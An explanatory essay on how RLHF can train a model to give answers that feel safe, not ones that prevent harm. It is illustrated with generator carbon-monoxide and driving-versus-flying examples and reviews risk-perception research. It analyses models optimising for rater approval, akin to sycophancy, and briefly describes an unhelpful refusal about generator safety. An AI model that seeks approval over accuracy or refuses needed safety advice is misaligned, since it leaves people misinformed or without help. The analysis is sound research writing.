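# How human feedback can train AI to make people feel safe rather than be safe

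## Risk, the feeling of safety, and training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give the answers that people would probably prefer. Chatbot developers adopted it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can read two answers and pick one. The raters who make these choices rely on their own sense of danger, which differs in consistent ways from the recorded danger. People tend to fear hazards that seem catastrophic and strange, and to worry little about ordinary hazards that seem to be under their own control. A model trained on raters' choices can therefore learn to give the answer that feels safe instead of the one that prevents harm.

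"People respond to the hazards they perceive," wrote the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) in *Facts vs. Fears*, and if those perceptions are faulty, efforts at protection will probably be misdirected. They had regulators, legislators and voters in mind. With RLHF, raters' perceptions matter too, because they shape the advice given to strangers about hazards the raters themselves will never face.

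### Two questions

People who lose electricity in a storm may ask whether they can run a petrol generator in the garage with the door open. A reassuring answer might be, "Yes, that should be fine, as long as you keep the door fully open and check on the generator occasionally." An accurate answer would be, "No. The exhaust can kill you within minutes, and an open door does not make it safe. Put the generator outside, at least 20 feet (6 metres) from the house and away from windows and vents."

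The accurate answer follows the advice of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Its *Carbon Monoxide Information Center* tells people never to use a portable generator inside a home or garage, even with doors and windows open. One portable generator can produce as much carbon monoxide as hundreds of cars, and the gas has no colour or smell, so checking on the generator gives no warning of it. CPSC adds that 74 percent of deaths linked to portable generators happened at fixed-structure homes, and that half happened in the four coldest months, when people run generators during power cuts. The agency links more than 100 US deaths a year to portable generators. An earlier estimate in CPSC (2022), based on a report covering 2011 to 2021, was about 85 a year.

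When someone asks, "Would it be safer to drive 1,000 km than to fly?", the error tends to go the other way. An alarmed answer might be, "Driving is the more cautious choice. Any flight could end in a catastrophic crash, and in your own car you can pull over whenever conditions look bad." An accurate answer would be, "No. On US figures, the risk of death is about 7 in a million for driving 1,000 km and below 1 in 10 million for one airline flight."

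The reassuring answer about the generator gives false reassurance, meaning that it understates a risk. The alarmed answer about the flight is a false alarm because it overstates a risk, and it also gives false reassurance about the road.

### Actual risk and the micromort

Calling an answer false in this sense requires a measure of danger that does not depend on how anyone feels about it. Actual risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, estimated from the best available records or models. A 1 percent chance of losing two days' work and a 0.01 percent chance of losing 200 days' work are equal risks, each with an expected loss of 0.02 days. Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges the hazard to be, and it can differ from actual risk by a large factor.

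When every risk being compared is a risk of death, the severity is the same and only the probabilities matter. These are usually measured in micromorts. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so 10 micromorts is a 1 in 100,000 chance.

The driving figure can be worked out from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). NHTSA, the US road safety agency, projects 36,640 deaths for the year, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. A distance of 1,000 km is about 621 miles, so the risk is

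621 × 1.10 / 100,000,000 ≈ 6.8 in a million,

or 6.8 micromorts. For flying, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported 387 deaths among nearly 5 billion passengers on scheduled airlines in 2025. That is 78 deaths per billion passengers carried, or about 0.08 micromort per flight. The drive is nearly 90 times as dangerous as the flight. At the US rate, some 11 km of driving carries the same risk as one average flight, so for many travellers the road to the airport is the most dangerous part of the journey.

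The car figure is per kilometre and the aeroplane figure is per flight because the two risks accumulate differently. A driver's exposure grows with every kilometre. Much of a flight's danger lies in take-off and landing, so a long flight is not much riskier than a short one, but a connection roughly doubles the risk of a journey. According to MIT News, the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett regards deaths per boarding as the most defensible measure because people about to board want to know the risk of that flight. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which published a comparison of everyday risks in May 2026, likewise advises a per-trip measure for worries about a single trip and annual or lifetime measures for public health. Its study also gives rates per mile, which AviationPros reports as 6.9 deaths per billion miles for cars and light trucks and 1.1 per 100 billion miles for US airlines.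 The university's aviation safety centre receives money from Boeing, although the centre's representatives say Boeing took no part in the study.

The risk also depends on the country. In Great Britain, about 2 car occupants die per billion miles, according to official figures published by the road safety charity Brake. The rates compare as follows when converted to micromorts.

| Journey | What the rate counts | Micromorts | Source |
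|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km by road, United States | all road deaths, per vehicle mile | 6.8 | NHTSA |
| 1,000 km by car or light truck, United States | deaths per passenger mile | 4.3 | AviationPros |
| 1,000 km by car, Great Britain | deaths of car occupants, per mile | 1.2 | Brake |
| One airline flight, worldwide | deaths per passenger carried | 0.08 | ICAO |
| 1,000 km by airline, United States | deaths per passenger mile | 0.007 | AviationPros |

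The NHTSA rate is higher than the per-passenger rate partly because it includes the deaths of pedestrians and cyclists and divides by vehicle miles rather than passenger miles. It also averages over very different roads, with state rates in 2025 ranging from 2.9 micromorts per 1,000 km in Rhode Island to 9.9 in New Mexico. The flying figure depends heavily on one accident, which caused 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025. Without it, the rate would have been about a third as high. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four that year, even though deaths rose. The MIT estimate for 2018 to 2022 is steadier because it covers a longer period, and its one death per 13.7 million boardings comes to 0.07 micromort, close to ICAO's figure. None of these corrections changes the answer to the traveller's question, since even on British roads the drive is about 15 times as dangerous as the flight.

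Micromorts measure only the risk of death. For every 2 deaths of car occupants in Great Britain, there are about 41 serious injuries. A full estimate of the actual risk of driving would include these injuries, weighted by severity.

There is no such simple figure for the generator. CPSC counts the deaths, but calculating the risk would also require knowing how many people start a generator in a garage, which nobody counts. Averaged over the US population of roughly 340 million, 100 deaths a year is about 0.3 micromort per person. That average is correct but doesn't help someone about to start a generator in a garage, since almost none of those 340 million people ever do so. The asker needs the risk of doing this particular thing, which has to be estimated by modeling how quickly the exhaust of such an engine fills a space of that size.

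### How choices between answers train a model

RLHF begins with a pretrained model. Developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, so it can continue a question about generators with the official advice, a forum user's dismissive reply, or a joke. They usually then train it on sample answers so that it behaves like an assistant. For any question x, the resulting model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Researchers call this assignment the base policy and write it π_base(y|x).

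The raters come in at the next stage. A rater reads a question with two answers and picks one. From many such picks, developers fit a reward model, a further network that gives each answer a single number, its score r. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50 percent if they are equal, 73 percent if answer A leads by 1, and 88 percent if it leads by 2. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until its probabilities match the raters' picks as closely as possible. If 60 percent of raters choose the reassuring generator answer over the accurate one, the reassuring answer will score about 0.4 higher.

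This calculation doesn't include carbon monoxide itself, which can affect the scores only through what the raters know or believe about it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the general point in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of a related fault, models' tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They describe any systematic tilt in a reward learned from preferences as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution".

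In the last stage, developers train the model to earn high scores. A model that chased the score alone could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy. As Shapira and colleagues write it, training maximises

average score − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy. The number β is the optimisation strength, which sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

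π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x).

Each answer starts with its probability under the base policy, and training multiplies that probability by exp(β·r), where r is the answer's score. Dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to one. If two answers to the same question differ by 1 in score, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer against the other by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 20 when β = 3. This is how training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. An answer that the base policy never gives keeps a probability of zero. The formula describes an ideal, which practical algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) approach when a sufficiently flexible network is trained almost to convergence.

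Many papers instead define β as the weight on the penalty. The exponent is then r/β, so a larger β weakens the effect of the reward.

Developers train current models on human preferences, but also on written rules, feedback from other AI models, and tasks whose results a program can check, such as code that must pass tests.

### Three meanings of "safe"

When a developer asks raters which of two answers is safer, the raters may interpret "safer" in three different ways. One picks the answer that sounds more careful. Another picks the answer that follows the developer's guidelines on what the model must not say. A third tries to work out which answer would do less harm to someone who followed it. In many cases all three would agree. For example, a warning against mixing bleach with ammonia sounds careful, follows the guidelines and protects the reader's lungs. Agreement on easy cases like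 this can make "safer" seem less ambiguous than it is.

Suppose the reassuring answer to the generator question came with more precautions: "Safety first! Open the door fully, point the exhaust towards the street, keep children away and check the engine every half hour." A rater who judges by tone would find much to like in it. A rater who judges by the rules would object only if the guidelines mention generators or require the model to follow official safety advice. But a person who follows the answer is still running the engine in a garage. A curt "No, put it outside" would remove the danger without sounding careful.

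A refusal such as "I can't advise on generator safety; please consult a qualified electrician" also does well on tone and rules, because it sounds responsible and contains no dangerous instruction. But it leaves someone in a dark house without the advice they need to use their generator safely.

Rules help even less in the flight example. Suggesting that a nervous traveller take the car is ordinary advice, and it is hard to imagine a guideline that would forbid it. The alarmed answer also sounds cautious. Only a rater who asks about harm has reason to mark it down, and that rater needs to know roughly how the death rates for driving and flying compare.

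The reward model receives only the rater's choice, not these reasons, so a vote for a careful tone counts as much as a vote from someone who looked up the death rates. Asking raters to think only about harm doesn't solve the problem. Slovic and colleagues observed that lay people judging a risk seldom have statistics to hand and infer the danger from what they remember seeing or hearing. A rater who remembers twenty years of driving without a crash, and every air disaster that made the news, may judge flying to be more dangerous than driving.

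## How lay judgments of risk depart from the statistics

In the 1970s psychologists at Decision Research, a research group in Eugene, Oregon, began to measure how people misjudge danger. In some experiments people estimated how many deaths a hazard causes, and they made large, systematic errors. In others they rated how risky a hazard is, and their ratings also reflected things that a yearly death count leaves out, such as whether the hazard could kill thousands at once.

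### Estimates of how many people die

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues chose 41 causes of death with yearly totals in US public health records. They showed 106 pairs of these causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members they considered among the best-informed local residents. For each pair, participants marked the cause more likely to kill a randomly chosen American and estimated how many times more likely it was.

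The students chose correctly 71 percent of the time and the League members 77 percent, where guessing would give 50. Most people could usually tell which cause was deadlier if it killed at least twice as many people as the other. One exception was asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, yet most students chose tornadoes. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of students and 23 percent of League members chose strokes. On average, students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

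A wrong answer about a pair doesn't show which of the two causes a person has misjudged, so the researchers asked another 74 students to estimate yearly deaths directly. As a reference point, they told some of these students that motor vehicle accidents cause 50,000 deaths a year. The table compares that group's estimates with the records for ten of the causes. The estimates are geometric means, which a few extreme guesses affect less than they would an ordinary average.

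| Cause of death | Recorded US deaths per year | Students' estimate | Estimate divided by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 7.6 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.41 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 0.27 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 0.52 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.05 |
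| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.04 |

The students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Heart disease killed about 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' estimates for the two differed by a factor of only 68. This group went from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year. Students given 1,000 deaths by electrocution as a reference point did so at roughly 250, and they gave lower estimates for most causes. People seem to start from whatever number they have and adjust too little, so the size of the error depends partly on how the question is asked. A general reluctance to write very large numbers does not explain the pattern, because other students did not underestimate large ratios when Lichtenstein and colleagues had them compare how often words occur in English.

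The students also misjudged particular causes. Fires and drownings killed equal numbers of people, but the students thought fires killed about twice as many. They ranked homicide above suicide, although suicide was more common. The researchers attributed much of this to the availability heuristic, a term the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman coined for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Vivid deaths are easy to remember, and newspapers report them more often.

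To measure news coverage, the researchers went through 184 days of Eugene's daily newspaper. It reported 94 deaths by fire and 47 by drowning. Homicides received 9.6 times as many reports as suicides and at least 14 times the space, while deaths from diabetes and breast cancer never appeared. Of all the measures the researchers tried, the number of deaths reported from a cause best predicted how far students overestimated that cause, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 in the two groups. These results suggest that coverage influences judgments of risk, but they come from one local newspaper, and editors and readers may be drawn to the same kinds of death. The students' age may also matter, since few young people have seen friends die of strokes or diabetes.

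Warning people about these biases did not help. The researchers told 30 students that publicity, vivid images and personal memories distort such judgments, and the students did no better than 22 others who received no warning. In a second attempt, they showed students 19 badly misjudged pairs with earlier participants' average answers and asked them to improve on those answers. Among students who also read an explanation of the biases with worked examples, 53.8 percent of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52.4 percent among students who did not.

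People were also too sure of their answers. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes a follow-up in which participants stated the odds that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death. They gave odds of 100 to 1 or higher a quarter of the time, and about one in eight of those answers was wrong. When a developer collects ratings, a warning in the guidelines may therefore change little, and a confident rater may still be wrong.

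### Ratings of how risky things are

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues published a study of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some rated the benefits of each item, and others rated the risk of dying from it. Those rating risk gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others against it, so a 20 meant twice the risk.

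Everyone then rated the 30 items on nine scales from 1 to 7. Four covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how precisely the people exposed know the risk, and how precisely scientists know it. The other five covered how far skill or care can prevent death, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

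Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For example, hazards that people take on voluntarily also tend to seem controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, which replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores, and found that two were enough. The dread score is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening. The unknown score is high for hazards that seem new, poorly understood and slow to do harm. In 1987, Slovic published the best-known version of this analysis, a map that plots 81 hazards by their dread and unknown scores. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that how risky lay people rated a hazard, and how strictly they wanted it regulated, depended most on its dread score.

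*Rating the Risks* (1979) found the widest gap between lay and expert opinion on nuclear power. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, a club of business and professional people ranked it eighth, and 15 specialists in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The experts thought electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the lay groups did. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the three lay groups. According to the paper, this suggests that the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths.

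Much of the disagreement about nuclear power concerned the worst case. Almost 40 percent of participants expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment of the time, calculated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and that the odds against it were about 2,000,000 to 1 in any year. Those figures came from a model rather than accident records and left out later deaths from cancer, so they are a less reliable standard than the death counts for diabetes or road accidents.

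Slovic and colleagues write that lay people can estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but that their risk ratings differ from these estimates. People also give weight to factors such as the potential for catastrophe or harm to future generations. Whether this is a mistake or a matter of values is a separate question.

Critics of this kind of research object that its correlations usually come from ratings averaged over many people. Averaging cancels out individual differences and can make a pattern that is weak in each person look strong. If a feature shared by all participants accounts for 20 percent of the variation in each person's ratings on two scales, and the rest is independent noise, the two scales will correlate at 0.20 for one person and at about 0.95 for the averages of 75 people.

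When the students judged how many times deadlier one cause of death was than another, their average judgments correlated with the true ratios at 0.69, but the median student's correlation was only 0.45. Slovic and colleagues accept that no single map of hazards fits everyone. They cite a study by Vlek and Stallen, who used a different method and reached a similar two-dimensional map, but found that people weighted the two dimensions very differently. The averages are still relevant to RLHF because a reward model also pools many raters' choices.

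### The study repeated 35 years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated Fischhoff's study with nearly the same wording. In August 2013, they recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and dropped eight who had not read the instructions.

The order of the hazards barely changed between the 1978 and 2013 ratings, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefits. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were near the top for risk, and food colouring and food preservatives were at the bottom. Two factors again summarised the nine scales, accounting for 84 percent of the variation among the hazards.

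Other results did change, including the share of judgments in which participants said a hazard should be safer, which fell from half in 1978 to 26 percent in 2013. People still dreaded nuclear power, but it was no longer exceptional on the unknown factor, where it ranked tenth of the 30 hazards. The dread factor accounted for 37 percent of the variation, up from 21, and now included whether a hazard seemed involuntary and uncontrollable. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest better public knowledge and round-the-clock news as possible causes, but they could not test either. Their participants were also more varied than the League members, so some of the differences may come from the sample.

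### Dread

On the dread scale, participants rate whether people have learned to live with a risk and can think about it calmly, or whether they dread it "on the level of a gut reaction". Of the nine ratings in the 1978 data, only dread and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal correlated significantly with perceived risk. The correlation was 0.64 for dread and slightly stronger for fatality. Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, but in 2013 nuclear power scored 5.3 for dread and 64 for perceived risk, while X-rays scored 2.5 and 20.

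The 2013 participants dreaded commercial aviation far more than motor vehicles, with scores of 4.5 and 2.6, but still rated motor vehicles as riskier, 50 against 34. They ranked the two correctly but underestimated the difference. Their risk ratings differed by a factor of about 1.5, while US roads in 2025 killed about 95 times as many people as scheduled airlines did worldwide. They were rating the total risk to society, though, and someone choosing how to make one journey may answer differently.

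One proposed explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge how dangerous a hazard is by how bad it feels instead of working out how likely it is to cause harm. If people use the same feeling to judge both risk and benefit, hazards that feel bad should seem high in risk and low in benefit, and hazards that feel good should seem the reverse.

Neither Fischhoff's team nor Fox-Glassman and Weber found a significant relation between the average ratings of risk and benefit for the 30 hazards. But some participants had rated risks and others benefits, so the averages could not show whether the two judgments were linked within one person. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 analysis of individuals by Tiemann and Tiemann, which found one group who saw beneficial activities as safe and risky ones as useless, as the affect heuristic predicts. Another group considered some activities both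 very risky and very beneficial.

Griffiths (2015), in *Judging dread*, questioned whether the dread factor measures emotion. He gave 1,838 people from 28 countries an emotionally or neutrally worded version of a questionnaire. Emotional wording mainly affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change estimates of how severe the consequences would be, which had much more influence on the dread factor. Griffiths concluded that the factor is mostly an unemotional measure of severity.

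The original method's dread scale asks about a gut reaction, but across the 30 hazards in 2013 it correlated at 0.75 with the likelihood of a fatal outcome and at 0.68 with the potential for catastrophe. With so few hazards, it is hard to tell whether people rate one as risky because it frightens them or because they expect its consequences to be terrible.

Thinking about severity can lead to error. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people confuse the chance of dying if something happens with the overall chance of dying from it. A plane crash seems much more likely to be fatal than a car crash, but the figure of 0.08 micromort per flight already accounts for this. A traveller who raises that figure because "nobody survives a plane crash" counts the same danger twice.

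### Familiarity

Researchers have measured familiarity by asking how new a hazard is and how well scientists and the people exposed to it understand the risk. The usual account is that old and well-known hazards seem safer than they are. Swimming fits this account well. In 2013, participants rated it the oldest and most familiar of the 30 risks and gave it a perceived risk of 22, barely above bicycles. In the 1970s, experts had rated swimming riskier than lay people did, and students estimated fewer than 2,000 drownings a year when there were over 7,000.

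One plausible but poorly supported explanation is that people underestimate such hazards because they usually meet them in a harmless form. Nearly every swim ends safely, and most people who know someone with asthma or diabetes know a living person. Lichtenstein and colleagues tested this by asking 31 students how likely each of the 41 causes was to kill someone who suffered it. If the explanation were right, people should have underestimated the causes that are seldom fatal, but the ratings barely correlated with the errors.

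Familiarity with a hazard can mean being used to it, which seems to make it feel safer, or knowing what it can do, which seems to make it feel more dangerous. Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed ratings of riskiness with a regression, which estimates the effect of each scale while holding the others constant. One step towards "new" on the seven-point scale went with a perceived risk 14.4 points higher, as expected, but one step towards "known precisely" by the people exposed also went with a perceived risk 17.3 points higher. People who smoke or fight fires know what can happen to them, and these activities rank among the riskiest. In 1978 neither scale correlated significantly with perceived risk.

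A petrol generator in a garage is familiar to its owner only in the sense that they have seen engines all their life. They may not know how fast carbon monoxide builds up. If generators follow the 2013 pattern, both the familiarity with engines and the ignorance of the gas would lower the owner's perceived risk.

### Controllability

On the control scale, respondents rate how far someone exposed to a hazard can avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". In 2013 motor vehicles scored 4.4 and commercial aviation 2.7. A driver can slow down or pull over, but an airline passenger has no way to prevent a crash.

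Hazard ratings give mixed evidence that control lowers perceived risk. Low control was part of the dread factor in 2013, and hazards high on that factor had higher risk ratings. But in the regression, one step towards "controllable" was associated with a 14.7-point increase in perceived risk, and in 1978 the correlation between control and perceived risk was close to zero. The regression result is less surprising given that it compares hazards with similar scores for dread, catastrophe and choice, which in practice vary along with control. Coefficients like this one are also unstable with nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards.

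There is better evidence that people accept more risk when they feel in control. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (1985), an article about Slovic's work, reports that people tolerate more risk from driving and skiing than from industrial pollution and commercial airlines. The engineer Chauncey Starr had earlier estimated that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefits. Choosing a risk differs from controlling it, but participants' ratings of the two were closely linked.

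Control also affects how people judge their own danger compared with other people's. Slovic and colleagues cite research by Ola Svenson, who found that the great majority of people consider themselves better than average drivers, and by Neil Weinstein, who found that most expect a better than average chance of living past 80. This optimism is unrealistic because, although any one of these people may be right, most drivers cannot be safer than the typical driver. Ratings of the 30 hazards would not show this optimism, because participants rated the risk to society, not to themselves.

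Experience reinforces this optimism, because even bad drivers get home safely on nearly every trip. At the current US rate, a person who drives 15,000 km a year for 20 years runs a total risk of about 2,000 micromorts, or 0.2 percent. A driver five times as dangerous would run a risk of about 1 percent, so about 99 out of 100 such drivers would get through the 20 years without a fatal crash. Many would take this as proof of their skill. Slovic and colleagues note that news reports also reinforce the optimism, because the accidents in them happen to other people.

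The reassuring answer about the generator appeals to the same confidence, because opening the door and checking the engine make a careful person feel in control.

### Driving instead of flying after 11 September 2001

Avoiding a dreaded hazard can kill people if the alternative is more dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers crashed four airliners, Americans flew less and drove more. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) argued that more Americans died on the road because they avoided flying than had died as passengers on the four planes. He estimated that there were 353 extra road deaths from October to December 2001.

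The estimate depends on how many people would have died on the roads anyway. Another team projected that number from the change in road deaths between the first eight months of 2000 and those of 2001, and estimated 1,018 extra deaths for the same three months. Gigerenzer later estimated about 1,500 for the whole year after the attacks. *9/11, Act II* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2012) put the figure at about 1,600, some six times the number of people who died aboard the aircraft (256).

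At the 2025 US death rate, 353 deaths would result from about 32 billion miles of extra driving, and 1,018 deaths from about 93 billion. The death rate was higher in 2001, so the distances would be shorter, but the larger estimate would still imply nearly three times as much extra driving as the smaller one, unless driving became more dangerous.

*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* replied that Gigerenzer's design could not test his hypothesis. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures showed fewer miles flown, more miles driven and more traffic deaths, but not whether the additional drivers would otherwise have flown, or whether they were in the additional crashes.

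Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer then compared regions of the United States. The rise in traffic deaths varied widely between regions, and the increase in driving best explained the variation. Driving increased more near New York, where the attacks caused the most distress, but the opportunity to drive, measured by highways and cars per inhabitant, mattered more. The comparison makes it more likely that extra driving caused many of the deaths. But it relies on regional totals, so it cannot show how many of the drivers were afraid to fly.

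After the train bombings in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains, but neither car travel nor fatal accidents increased. In *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) found that after the London bombings of July 2005, people used the underground less and bicycle accidents rose. The number of deaths such fear causes depends on what people do instead, and staying at home or taking a bus may cause none.

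## Which departures are errors and which are values

Before developers can correct raters' feedback about danger, they have to decide what counts as a mistake. A rater might prefer an alarmed answer about flying because they wrongly believe that planes kill more travellers than cars do. But if they know the death rates and still think a plane crash is a worse way to die, their preference may not be a mistake. Psychologists and legal scholars have long argued over this distinction, mainly because they disagree about whether governments should regulate what the public fears or what kills the most people.

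### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

Suppose one hazard kills 100 people a year, one at a time. Another has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 10,000 people at once, and otherwise kills nobody. Its expected deaths are

0.01 × 10,000 = 100 a year,

the same as for the first hazard.

Anyone who believes that the disaster hazard kills more people on average is wrong, as the arithmetic shows. But two people can accept the arithmetic and still disagree about which hazard to spend more on preventing, without either making a factual mistake. One may choose the disaster because they think losing a whole town is worse than losing the same number of people in scattered accidents, since the survivors also lose their neighbours, schools and hospitals. The other may prefer to prevent the steady deaths because they are almost certain to happen.

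Experience is a poor guide to average deaths here. The disaster hazard has about an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of killing nobody in 20 years, while the steady hazard kills about 2,000 people over the same period. Most people judging by experience would therefore think the disaster hazard harmless, and after a disaster they would probably overestimate it.

A rating alone doesn't show whether it reflects a mistake or a preference. One rater may think that the disaster hazard kills 200 people a year on average. Another may know that the figure is 100 but count each death in a disaster as twice as bad. Both would rate the disaster hazard twice as risky as the steady one, but only the first would have reason to change the rating after seeing the correct figure.

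### The case for following the statistics

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's views of environmental health risks with those of its own experts. The public's greatest concerns included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts considered a high priority. The experts gave high priority to indoor air pollution and radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, but the public ranked these two lowest. The agency noted with concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's ranking.

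In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein opened with this comparison and argued that governments should generally follow the evidence about actual risk. He named Stephen Breyer, who wrote *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) before joining the US Supreme Court, as another supporter of this view. On a limited budget, spending heavily on a small risk can lead to more deaths by leaving less money for a larger one. Fear can also harm the person who feels it. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser include driving instead of flying among the harms of overreaction.

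Sunstein attributes much of this overreaction to probability neglect. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid the $20 loss rose from $1 at a 1 percent chance to $18 at a 99 percent chance. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

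If people pay in proportion to the odds, $7 for a 1 percent chance implies that avoiding a shock is worth $700, while $10 for a 99 percent chance implies that it is worth about $10. The participants knew the odds, so they did not have a false belief about frequency, but they seem to have made little use of what they knew. They may also have wanted to avoid the anxiety of waiting, which could be nearly as unpleasant at 1 percent as at 99. Sunstein cites other experiments in which the probability of a shock had no effect on people's physical arousal while they waited for it.

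Sunstein's own experiment gives weaker evidence about emotion. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Students who read a plain description would pay, on average, $71 to remove a risk of 1 in a million and $194 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, an increase of 173 percent. Students who read a gruesome description of the cancer would pay $133 and $241, an increase of only 81 percent. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The experiment gives clearer evidence that people respond too little to probability in general, since even the students who read the plain description would pay less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk.

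In another study that Sunstein cites, people felt much more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon when the risk was identical. The difference in source affected how threatened they felt almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. Sunstein treats this as probability neglect, but another possible reason is that radon seeps into a house from the ground, whereas somebody decided to produce the waste and put it near other people's homes.

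### The case for counting more than deaths

Slovic argued that lay people have a "rival rationality" that experts should respect. He listed seven features that can make one hazard less acceptable than another with the same expected deaths. Five of them, including dread and lack of choice, match scales from the 1978 study. The other two are unfairness to some groups and danger to future generations. For example, skiers choose their risk and enjoy the benefit, while a factory's neighbours may have had no say in the pollution they breathe and may gain nothing from it. It is therefore reasonable to object more strongly to the factory, even if it kills no more people than skiing does.

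Slovic later developed the argument with the law professor Dan Kahan and other colleagues in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). They were responding to Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005), which proposed leaving decisions about risk to experts whom politicians could not easily overrule. *Fear of Democracy* argues that many of the fears Sunstein calls irrational express people's views of what a good society looks like, and that handing decisions to experts would therefore remove citizens' values from the law along with their errors.

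Some objections to a hazard don't depend on how many people it kills. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan gives the example of people who oppose nuclear power because they think it wrong to leave toxic waste to later generations. Estimating the odds that those generations will find a solution doesn't answer this objection. Similarly, calculating that a handgun ban would save lives doesn't answer people who oppose gun control because they don't want to depend entirely on the state for protection.

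Sunstein doubts that such values explain most of the gap between the public and experts. He points out that the researchers in Slovic's studies, not the participants, introduced dread and fairness by providing scales for them. People who already thought a hazard killed many may have marked it as worse on every scale. Participants ranked smoking ninth among 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, a difference that is hard to explain by consent or fairness. A simpler explanation is that they thought smoking killed far more people.

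People may also overlook the benefits of what they fear. Sunstein takes an example from Howard Margolis, another critic of Slovic's approach. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts considered the risk small. When they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks, many changed their minds. Their values had probably not changed, but they could now weigh the risk against weeks without school.

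A reanalysis of Slovic's data gives each side some support. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) used average ratings of 84 hazards to find which features predicted perceived risk. Participants' own estimates of yearly deaths predicted it, but the threat they saw to future generations predicted it about twice as strongly. Estimated deaths had almost no relation to dread once the researchers controlled for the other features. This suggests that people care about more than the death count, as Slovic claimed. But hazards that brought pleasure or economic gain received lower risk ratings, which suggests that people partly rated whether a hazard was worth having. They could also be wrong that a technology threatens future generations.

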